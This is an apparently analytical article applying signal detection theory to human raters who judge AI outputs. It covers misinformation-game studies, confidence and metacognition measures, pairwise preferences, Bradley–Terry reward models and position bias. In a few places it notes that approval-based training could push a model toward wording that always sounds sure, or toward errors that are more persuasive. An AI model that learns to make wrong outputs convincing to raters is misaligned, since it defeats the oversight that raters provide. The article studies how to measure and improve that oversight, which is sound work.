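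Bad News is a browser game that teaches players to recognise six common misinformation techniques by having them spread misinformation to gain followers. Basol and colleagues reported in *Good News about Bad News* (2020) that playing it lowered people's ratings of the reliability of fake tweets by 0.60 standard deviations relative to a control group that played Tetris. But the test had 18 fake tweets and only three true ones, and the researchers focused on the fake ones, so someone who had come to distrust everything would also have done well.

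In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. They treated each point on the rating scale as a cutoff and built ROC curves from ratings given before and after play. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from fake. In Basol and colleagues' data, the shift toward "false" was 0.47 standard deviations, while discrimination improved by a statistically insignificant 0.09.

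*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports new data from four teams of undergraduates, who ran versions of the original experiment with 353 people in total and raised the number of true tweets to eight. After playing, people's belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true tweets by 0.51. The teams found no effect on AUC, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game did not change AUC than if it did.

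Two earlier studies found better discrimination after people played the Bad News game. In the first, the researchers invented the fake headlines, but the true ones had been so widely reported that many people already knew them. The second, with 1,002 people in India, found an improvement of 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used the second study's headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly. Each test had only two true headlines, so it measured each person's discrimination crudely, but the sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30.

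Researchers who favour such games have replied with signal detection analyses. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added practice with feedback to a game in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In their largest experiment, with 2,558 people, the game and the exercises together improved discrimination by just 0.06 standard deviations, and the game alone did not improve it.

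Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) give the stronger reply in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improve discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this persuasive but cautions that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake items that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them does not remove it.

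The critics, Graham and colleagues and Seabrooke and colleagues, measured AUC by joining the points on the curve with straight segments. Levi and colleagues found in simulations that this method is unreliable when cutoffs move a long way. Players who grow more suspicious give fewer high ratings, so their points bunch at the strict end of the curve and the segments miss more of the area under it. That could hide a small gain in discrimination, but it would not explain why belief in true tweets fell almost as much as belief in false ones. The evidence that Bad News can make people distrust true items is therefore fairly strong, while the size of any gain in discrimination is still in dispute.

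### Moving the cutoff on purpose

Researchers can test a measure of sensitivity by changing something that should affect only the cutoff. For example, in *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six language models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The prompt said that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by AI, while the texts stayed the same.

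Laubrock calculated sensitivity as √2·z(AUC), using each model's graded preference between the two answers instead of a confidence rating. The measure therefore did not depend on the equal-width assumption. There were 72 comparisons between the prompts that stated 20% and 80%.

| | All 72 comparisons | The 14 in which the answers varied enough |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion moved reliably | 42 | 14 |
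| Sensitivity moved reliably | 28 | 3 |
| Average change in sensitivity, ignoring direction | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The criterion moved by 1.19 on average, and every shift was toward "AI". In 24 comparisons it stayed the same because the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the share stated in the prompt. Changing the order of the two answer options also moved the criterion more than sensitivity, by 0.78 compared with 0.16.

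The check mostly succeeded, but a change of 0.14 is not negligible. In Laubrock's main finding, assistant training lowered sensitivity by 0.34 on average, and a careless change of prompt could have produced a good part of that drop in a single comparison. Laubrock therefore averaged sensitivity over both answer orders and compared models only on identical prompts. The changes caused by the stated share had no consistent direction, so they would tend to cancel out across many comparisons.

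The same check would suit people who rate AI outputs. Two groups could judge the same batch, with one told that 20% of the outputs are correct and the other told that 80% are. If the raters had a d′ of 1.5 and believed what they were told, c should differ between the groups by ln 16 / 1.5, or about 1.85, according to the formula for the most accurate cutoff. Real raters would probably shift less, as the people who labelled blood cells seem to have done. Paying one group more for each error caught would also move the cutoff, and nobody would have to be told a false base rate.

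With people, however, a change in sensitivity would be harder to interpret. A language model processes the whole text whatever share of errors the prompt states, but a person who expects few errors may stop reading early, which would lower their actual sensitivity. Recording how long raters spend on each output and how many tests they write would help show whether the change comes from a faulty measure or from raters checking less.

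## How confident are raters when they approve wrong outputs?

When a rater expresses some doubt about a wrong output but approves it anyway, an employer can ask a second person to check it, but an approval given with full confidence provides no such warning. The confidence ratings used to plot an ROC curve can also show whether raters have any idea which of their verdicts are mistaken.

### Confidence, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

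The invented rater from the previous section judged 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs on a five-level scale. The rater approved 30 of the wrong outputs, 10 at 100% confidence and 20 at 75%. These counts show how confident the rater was in wrong approvals, but not whether that confidence was justified.

Calibration is how closely a rater's stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct. Of the 56 outputs this rater rated at 100%, 82% were correct, and of the 54 rated at 75%, 63% were correct, so the rater was overconfident at both levels. But calibration depends on the base rate. If 90% of all the outputs had been correct and the rater had judged correct and wrong outputs just as before, 94% of those rated at 75% would have been correct, and the rater would have looked underconfident at that level.

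Metacognitive sensitivity is how well people's confidence distinguishes their right verdicts from their wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of someone who gets 60% of questions right, but puts the chance of being right at 90% after every correct answer and 80% after every mistake. These estimates are much too high, but they separate right answers from mistakes perfectly. Someone who said 60% every time would be perfectly calibrated but have no metacognitive sensitivity.

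A single score can hide this difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The first person scores 0.26 and the second 0.24, so the second looks slightly better despite having no idea which answers were mistakes.

### Second-order curves and meta-d′

Researchers measure metacognitive sensitivity by comparing a rater's confidence in right verdicts with their confidence in wrong ones. Ratings run from 0%, a certain rejection, to 100%, a certain approval, so both ends of the scale count as full confidence. The invented rater was right 150 times out of 200.

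| Confidence in the verdict | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (rated 100% or 0%) | 81 | 12 |
| Fairly sure (rated 75% or 25%) | 54 | 27 |
| Unsure (rated 50%, counted as a rejection) | 15 | 11 |

The rater was certain of 54% of the right verdicts and 24% of the wrong ones. Including "fairly sure" verdicts raises these figures to 90% and 78%. Plotting these pairs produces a second-order ROC curve with an area of 0.66, which is the chance that the rater was more confident in a random right verdict than in a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The area of 0.81 in the previous section compared correct outputs with wrong outputs, so the two figures do not conflict.

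The area can also differ between approvals and rejections. For this rater it is 0.62 for approvals and 0.74 for rejections, so confidence is less informative for approvals, the verdicts that let errors through. The rater may still have as much insight when approving as when rejecting. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, had 35 students look for animals in rapid sequences of pictures, and made the animals hard to see in two ways. Accuracy was about 70% with both methods, but confidence separated right "no" answers from wrong ones better with one than the other. Based on their modelling, they attribute this difference to curves of unequal width. If wrong outputs vary more than correct ones, some will look extremely convincing, and raters will approve those with confidence.

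The d′ formula does not suit the second-order rates, because the distributions behind them are not normal and differ in width, even when the first-order distributions are normal and equally wide. The area avoids this problem, but it depends on how hard the task is, because raters who are guessing cannot know which of their guesses were right. If outputs became harder to judge, the area would shrink even if raters were using their evidence as well as before.

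Maniscalco and Lau developed meta-d′ to account for difficulty. It is the d′ that a rater with ideal insight would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Suppose two raters each judge 1,000 outputs, half of them correct, with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0.

| | Certain when right | Certain when wrong | d′ | Meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 500 of 841 (59%) | 23 of 159 (14%) | 2 | 2 |
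| Rater B | 500 of 841 (59%) | 57 of 159 (36%) | 2 | 1 |

Both raters have a d′ of 2, and Rater A's confidence is as informative as that allows. Rater B is certain about far more wrong verdicts, a pattern an ideal rater would show only with a d′ of 1, so Rater B's meta-d′ is 1. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, which is 1 for Rater A and 0.5 for Rater B. In Fleming and Lau's terms, Rater B loses half of the evidence behind each verdict when judging how confident to be in it.

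Meta-d′ works less well in practice than in theory. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets and found that many still depended strongly on task performance. Most also gave the same person quite different scores on different occasions. The measures were imprecise with few trials. When Rahnev altered 2% of the confidence ratings to make them slightly less informative, scores fell by about one standard deviation of their normal fluctuation with 400 trials, but by only a third of one with 50. Few studies of AI oversight collect even 50 judgments per person, so most can at best compare groups.

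### Confidence before and after feedback training

Wen and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that after training, raters in the reading task approved more wrong answers at 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75%. The researchers suggest that programming raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare a program free of bugs.

The confidence ratings in the programming task cannot be read as probabilities, because the payments favoured claims of full confidence. A rater who was 75% sure earned $3.50 on average by saying so and $7 by claiming certainty. In the reading task, pay did not depend on stated confidence, so raters had no financial reason to choose carefully between 75% and 100%.

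Under a proper scoring rule, raters earn the most on average by reporting their confidence honestly. One such rule deducts a multiple of the squared gap used in the Brier score, which is the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the rater is right, 0 if wrong). If the true chance of being right is q and the rater states f, the average squared gap is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when f equals q.

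The change in the ratings is still informative, because the same payments applied to both models' outputs. The difference between the tasks also goes against the incentives, because programming raters who chose 75% gave up money. Many of them probably had real doubts. Wen and colleagues found more confident wrong approvals in the reading task, but they give confidence only for wrong outputs. If raters also became more certain about correct outputs, their metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones, may not have changed.

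### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured people's confidence in both correct and wrong answers. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. Each participant judged 40 answers and never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

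To measure calibration error, they grouped judgments with similar stated confidence and calculated the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group. They then averaged the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. The first experiment, with 122 people, used the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
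|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people did little better than chance. People's AUC measures how well they discriminated between outputs, as in the previous section, and corresponds to a d_a of only 0.3 to 0.4 if the curves are normal. The models' AUC is metacognitive because each model assessed its own answers.

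The choice of questions could explain some of people's overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% on a broad sample to 63% on the test. Someone with a realistic view of the model's general accuracy would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on the test. This cannot explain the result for PaLM2, which was about 50% accurate on both sets of questions and for which people had the largest calibration error.

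A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", with moderate evidence of no difference between the two. Like leniency, length therefore raised people's ratings of both correct and wrong answers.

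Discrimination improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers estimated this by keeping only the judgments where the two matched, and AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. They chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the boundaries they tried was 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the best ones. The improvement also depends on the model's wording following its internal confidence, and training that rewards approval could favour wording that always sounds sure.

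### Confident approval of faulty code

Programmers seem to have the same difficulty. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, lines of code that check whether a function's result has a required property. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their approval rates were therefore 0.74 for correct assertions (H) and 0.51 for incorrect ones (F), which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a lenient criterion of −0.33.

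Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Comments that left out part of what an assertion checked raised confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 without a comment. These incomplete comments also made participants less accurate than complete comments did.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's program was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the supplied checks did not catch, and in two it visibly failed the checks. Participants could inspect, test and change the code before handing it over.

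Participants left the silent defect in place in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had not (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Seeing their results between rounds did not make their confidence a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect.

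One reason may be that people were reassured by checks that could not have revealed the defect. In all but six cases they did something beyond running the supplied checks, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own work.

Visible failures may have made participants more careful for a short time, but the evidence is weak. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people contributed to the second figure, which is unusually low and accounts for most of the difference. It is also doubtful that visible failures helped, because participants fixed about 39% of silent defects before they had seen one and 40% afterwards.

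### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A rater who cannot judge an output can also say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether AI advice discourages this. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

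In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could ask AI for advice declined 6% of the time. The effect persisted when the advice appeared automatically, and when people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. However, in two of the three experiments with payments, people with AI declined somewhat more often when money was at stake.

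One experiment also measured confidence. Without payments, people who had no AI reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence was about right on average. Those with access to AI reported 76 and got 10% right.

Given that confidence, it was reasonable for people with AI to answer. Under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving if it was more likely right than wrong, and they put their chances of being right at about 74% on average. Their mistake was believing the advice. Almost all of it was wrong, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether people would have been more confident in good advice than in bad. Trusting a model that is usually reliable would be sensible. But raters always see an AI answer. If it affects them the same way, they will choose "unsure" less often than they should, and an employer who rechecks only the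 items marked "unsure" will miss many errors.

### Weighting labels and choosing items for review

Confidence ratings are useful when a rater's less confident approvals are more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose an employer sends every approval made at 75% confidence to a second reviewer. The first column below uses the invented rater's counts. In the second, the rater approves the same numbers of correct and wrong outputs but is certain about more of the wrong ones.

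| | Original outputs | More convincing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved at 100% | 46 | 46 |
| Correct outputs approved at 75% | 34 | 34 |
| Wrong outputs approved at 100% | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs approved at 75% | 20 | 10 |
| Approvals sent to review | 54 | 44 |
| *Errors among them* | 20 | 10 |
| *Errors expected in a random sample of that size* | 15 | 12 |

Choosing outputs by the raters' confidence finds a third more errors than choosing at random when the outputs are the original ones. It finds fewer errors than choosing at random when the errors are more convincing, even though H, F and the usual d′ are unchanged.

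Weighting labels by confidence can fail in the same way. Among the original outputs, 82% of approvals made at 100% confidence were correct, as were 63% of those made at 75%, and a developer might train a reward model to use these figures as the chance that an approval is correct. In the second set, the figures are 70% at 100% confidence and 77% at 75%, so the old weights favor the less reliable approvals. Raters' stated probabilities helped when Epping and colleagues corrected them against images with known answers and averaged them over nine people, but a correction fitted to one model's outputs may not suit the next model's. A developer can check whether confidence still separates correct approvals from wrong ones by mixing outputs with gold labels into each new batch and calculating the second-order area for approvals alone.

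Where confidence varies little with accuracy, time may be a better signal. Kaufman and colleagues' participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 on those they accepted. In the study of coding agents, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 where they did not, though the longer time includes the fixing. They also rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded, and this held among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another. But slower approvals can be risky too, since Wen and colleagues' programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

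## What can preferences between two outputs reveal?

Much of the feedback that developers collect consists of choices between two outputs, such as the Chatbot Arena data that Wen and colleagues used for their general reward. When one output is correct and the other wrong, psychologists call the choice a forced-choice trial. Signal detection theory predicts how often the rater will choose correctly.

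### From two impressions to one choice

Assume again that the two curves are normal and equally wide, and that the rater picks whichever output looks more convincing. The difference between the two impressions then averages d′. Each impression has a variance of 1, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The rater is right whenever the difference favours the correct output:

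proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ, the inverse of the z-transform, converts standard deviations back into a proportion. A rater whose cutoff is at the midpoint judges a proportion Φ(d′/2) of single outputs correctly.

| d′ | Right on single outputs | Right on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

A rater who judges 69% of single outputs correctly would, with the same ability, judge 76% of pairs correctly, because a pair gives the rater two pieces of evidence. To compare the tasks, one can convert the proportion correct on pairs (PC) to d′ using the formula d′ = √2·z(PC).

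Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, tested the same people on both kinds of task, using faint visual signals. The signal strength that gave a d′ of 1 was nearly the same in the two tasks, as the theory predicts. It is unknown whether the match is as close for long texts.

The proportion of pairs a rater judges correctly equals the AUC of the single-output task. Suppose a wrong output looks convincing to a certain degree. The chance that a correct output looks more convincing is the hit rate the rater would have with a cutoff at that degree. Averaging this hit rate over all wrong outputs gives the average height of the ROC curve, which is the area under it. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* presents this argument in integrals, and it works for curves of any shape. The invented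 rater from earlier sections has an AUC of about 0.82, so they should choose correctly in about 82% of pairs.

That prediction applies to pairs drawn at random, but in feedback data both outputs usually answer the same question. If some questions make every answer look plausible, the effect cancels within a pair, and raters may do better than predicted from their AUC.

### When raters favour one position

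Forced choice avoids the cutoff problem only if raters have no preference for the first or second position. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* notes that a series of studies found such biases. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts a classic experiment in which people chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

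The correction treats "choosing the first output" as the response. Let H₁ be how often the rater chooses the first output when it is the correct one, and F₁ how often the rater chooses it when it is wrong. Then:

d′ = [z(H₁) − z(F₁)] / √2

position bias = −½[z(H₁) + z(F₁)]

Suppose a rater chooses the first output in 90% of pairs where it is correct and 45% of pairs where it is wrong. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the rater is right 72.5% of the time, and the simple formula gives a d′ of 0.85. The corrected d′ is 1.00, and the bias is −0.58. A negative bias means the rater favours the first output.

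Some researchers don't divide by √2. *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, a study of musical pitch, omits this step, so its d′ values are 41% larger than they would be on the scale used here.

Randomizing the order stops position bias from favouring one model, but it does not correct the wrong choices the bias causes. An average can also hide the bias. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected over 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The mean was −0.003, which they interpret as low position bias, but raters' biases towards opposite positions would cancel out. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of comparisons in which a rater chose option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%.

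### Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and reward models

Thurstone's 1927 model of preferences is the forced-choice formula without the assumption of equal widths. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, give the chance that item i beats item j as:

P = Φ[(μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)]

Here μ is an item's average impression and σ its standard deviation. If both standard deviations are 1 and the averages differ by d′, this becomes Φ(d′/√2).

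Developers usually train reward models with a similar formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P = 1 / [1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)]

The reward model assigns each output a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Thurstone's model assumes normal noise. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails. The choice of model makes little difference for most pairs. For example, a d′ of 1 under Thurstone's model and a reward gap of 1.15 under Bradley–Terry both give 76% correct choices. But if both gaps triple, raters choose the wrong output in 1.7% of pairs under Thurstone's model and 3.0% under Bradley–Terry.

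Signal detection theory usually attributes the noise in raters' choices to variation within each rater, whose impression of the same output could differ tomorrow. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula by assuming that each rater always makes the same choice on a given pair and that the randomness comes from which rater the developer happens to hire. If no rater judges the same pair twice, the data are compatible with both explanations.

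Carelessness also adds noise. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe two ways to model it. In one, a careless rater responds as if the reward gap were smaller, which has the same effect as a lower d′. In the other, the rater labels some pairs at random. A rater who does this for 20% of pairs will be right at most 90% of the time, even when the answers are obvious. Very easy pairs with known answers can therefore expose random labelling, and Liu and colleagues recommend mixing in these "golden questions" and making them look like ordinary ones.

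Under either formula, only differences between scores affect the choices. Adding 5 to every score leaves the choices unchanged, as does adding a different number for each question if raters compare only answers to the same question. Preferences alone therefore cannot establish a score above which an output counts as correct. Sun and colleagues also point out that each output typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate its score from features it shares with other outputs, possibly including length and tone.

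### Leniency cancels out

If a lenient rater finds everything a little more convincing, both impressions rise by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The three raters below all have a d′ of 1.

| Criterion (c) | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Right on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strict) | 50% | 16% | 76% |
| −0.5 (lenient) | 84% | 50% | 76% |
| −1 (very lenient) | 93% | 69% | 76% |

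If one rater approves 16% of wrong outputs and another approves 69%, no analysis of their preferences could reveal which is which. A preference dataset therefore can't provide a false-positive rate, even if every output has a gold label.

For the same reason, comparing a new model with an old one can be misleading. In the first section, making every output look 0.44 standard deviations more convincing raised the false-positive rate from 30% to 47%. Raters comparing a wrong output from before this shift with a wrong one from after it would prefer the newer one Φ(0.44/√2), or 62%, of the time. Developers often report such a "win rate" as progress, even though both outputs here are wrong.

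### When both outputs are wrong

If a model is right 30% of the time and the two outputs in a pair are independent, 42% of pairs contain one correct output and one wrong one, 9% contain two correct outputs, and 49% contain two wrong ones. The share with two wrong outputs is probably higher in real data, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

When both outputs are wrong, a rater who must choose still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it above the other. This may be useful if the chosen output is closer to the truth. If it is not, the example trains the reward model to favor whatever made one mistake look better than the other. Under a single-output protocol, a rater who noticed both errors would give both outputs the same low score.

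There is little direct evidence about how much harm these pairs do. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared training on 2,000 pairs of high-quality responses with training on 2,000 pairs of low-quality ones. The high-quality pairs gave better results for one model (a length-adjusted win rate of 4.20% against 3.27%) and slightly worse ones for another (2.68% against 2.88%). But the benchmark, AlpacaEval, measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's responses, so it would probably not show whether the model had learned to make its mistakes more persuasive.

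### Choosing the better output or the correct one

Raters asked for the "better" output may consider style as well as correctness, so a low score does not necessarily mean that they missed the error. For example, a rater with a d′ of 2 would choose correctly in 92% of pairs if they judged only correctness. Suppose the rater also values polish, and that polish is unrelated to correctness and shifts the comparison by an amount with a standard deviation of 2. The proportion correct then falls to Φ(2/√6), or 79%, and the formula gives a d′ of only 1.15. If wrong outputs are more polished on average, the proportion correct can fall below 50%.

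One study kept style nearly constant. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write two factual answers to each of 100 prompts, then planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one answer of each pair. Three non-experts compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs ties and preferred the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.04. Counting half the ties as correct lowers the proportion to 72% and d′ to 0.82. The lower figure is safer because people are more likely to call a tie when they cannot find the error.

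In the same study, Findeis and colleagues paired correct reference solutions to difficult programming problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. Ordinary AI judges preferred the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. A judge that saw no difference between the programs would have scored 50%, so these judges were responding to something other than correctness, possibly a style they shared with GPT-4. Letting one judge run the code raised its score from 38% to 72%. On the factual answers, a more detailed prompt alone raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 78%, so the lower figure underestimated what the model could detect.

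People's preferences can depend heavily on length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to evaluate legal work by Claude Opus 4.6, which had been instructed to write at one of three quality levels. The lawyers compared outputs in pairs for some tasks and scored each output against an expert checklist for others.

| | Direct comparison | Checklist scores |
|---|---|---|
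| Intended better output ranked higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Yang and colleagues also compared the checklist scores two at a time, so the extra evidence in a pair does not explain this gap. The gap may come from the checklists themselves, since the two outputs received the same score in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

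The better outputs were also usually longer. When Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker outputs to be longer than the better ones, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would reduce the overall figure to about 56%, close to the checklist result. They caution that length may be part of quality in legal work, where thorough answers need more words. The intended quality level is also a weaker standard than a gold label, because nobody checked that each "excellent" output was better than its "good" counterpart.

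### Choices that people do not recognize

Wu tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their preference. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. After some choices, they saw the response they had selected alone on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that said they had selected it.

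In 91% of the 200 swapped trials, participants wrote a justification without mentioning that they had rejected the response. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% includes both people who did not notice the swap and people who noticed but did not object. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the manipulation even though they had not objected to any of their swaps. Some justifications also matched the original choice instead of the text on the page. The reported 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% is probably too narrow, because it treats each person's four trials as independent.

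The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference data, because a person can choose the correct output for a good reason and forget a moment later which of two unfamiliar texts it was. Some projects collect written justifications as a check on quality. The experiment is better evidence against relying on these, because people can evidently write a plausible defence of an output they rejected.

Repeated choices are a more direct test of stability. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If every pair were equally difficult and nobody remembered their earlier answers, 68% agreement would mean that a rater picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time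 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). So at least some of the noise comes from inconsistency within raters, not just differences between them. However, these preferences were about how an AI system uses personal information, and choices between a correct and a wrong answer may be steadier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often construct preferences on the spot, but expect preferences to be stable where the difference in quality is clear.

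Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Between one-sixth and one-third of them had to be reversed before the average gap in reward halved, while the models' accuracy at predicting preferences changed little. Wu considers this a failure of the accuracy measure. But the Bradley–Terry model should still rank responses in the same order, with smaller gaps in reward, because when fewer than half the labels are reversed at random, the better response wins less often but still wins most of the time. Reversals concentrated on close pairs, where raters are least consistent, did much more damage.

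### Adding a verdict on each output

Single-output scores have a weakness too, because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters agreed more on pairwise choices. Pairwise comparison therefore helps with ranking outputs, but some of the variation it removes comes from differences in raters' leniency, which a study of false approvals needs to measure.

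Some protocols let raters reject both outputs. Wang and colleagues let raters mark "Neither response is valid", then removed every comparison that at least one rater had marked this way. This keeps the most obvious failures out of the training data, but it leaves in pairs where both outputs are wrong but convincing enough that nobody flagged them. The published comparisons also don't show how often raters rejected both outputs.

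*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used four labels: A, B, "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". Raters had to put correctness first and consider style only to break ties, which reduces the risk that they prefer a wrong answer because it is well written. But the last label does not separate raters who judged both outputs bad from raters who could not judge. The raters also saw the reference answer, so their choices do not measure how well people detect errors unaided.

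In Cohere's protocol, described in *Command A* (2025), raters score each of two outputs from 1 to 5, may label common faults, and then give a preference, with ties allowed. If the outputs had gold labels, the separate scores would yield H, F and an ROC curve, and the preferences would yield a proportion correct to compare with the AUC. A rater who scored the correct output higher for accuracy but preferred the wrong one would have seen the error and still chosen the wrong output for its style. Raters would have to score the first output before seeing the second to keep the scores comparable with ordinary single-output ratings, because a rater who sees two conflicting answers knows that at least one is wrong.

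## How should partly correct answers be scored?

Every example so far has treated an output as either correct or wrong. That works for multiple-choice answers, but a long answer can contain 49 true statements and one false one. Someone has to decide how much error makes such an answer wrong before calculating H or F.

### One error in fifty claims

The strictest rule labels an answer correct only if every claim in it is true. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. The expected share of answers with no errors is then 0.98 raised to the number of claims, which is 82% for answers with 10 claims, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. The model is equally accurate per claim in all three cases, but the rule labels most of its 50-claim and 100-claim answers wrong.

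Among answers with 50 claims, 58% of those labelled wrong contain exactly one error. Approving one of these adds as much to the false-positive rate as approving an answer that is entirely wrong. Single-error answers inflate the rate less if errors cluster, as they do when a model misreads a question and gets many claims wrong at once.

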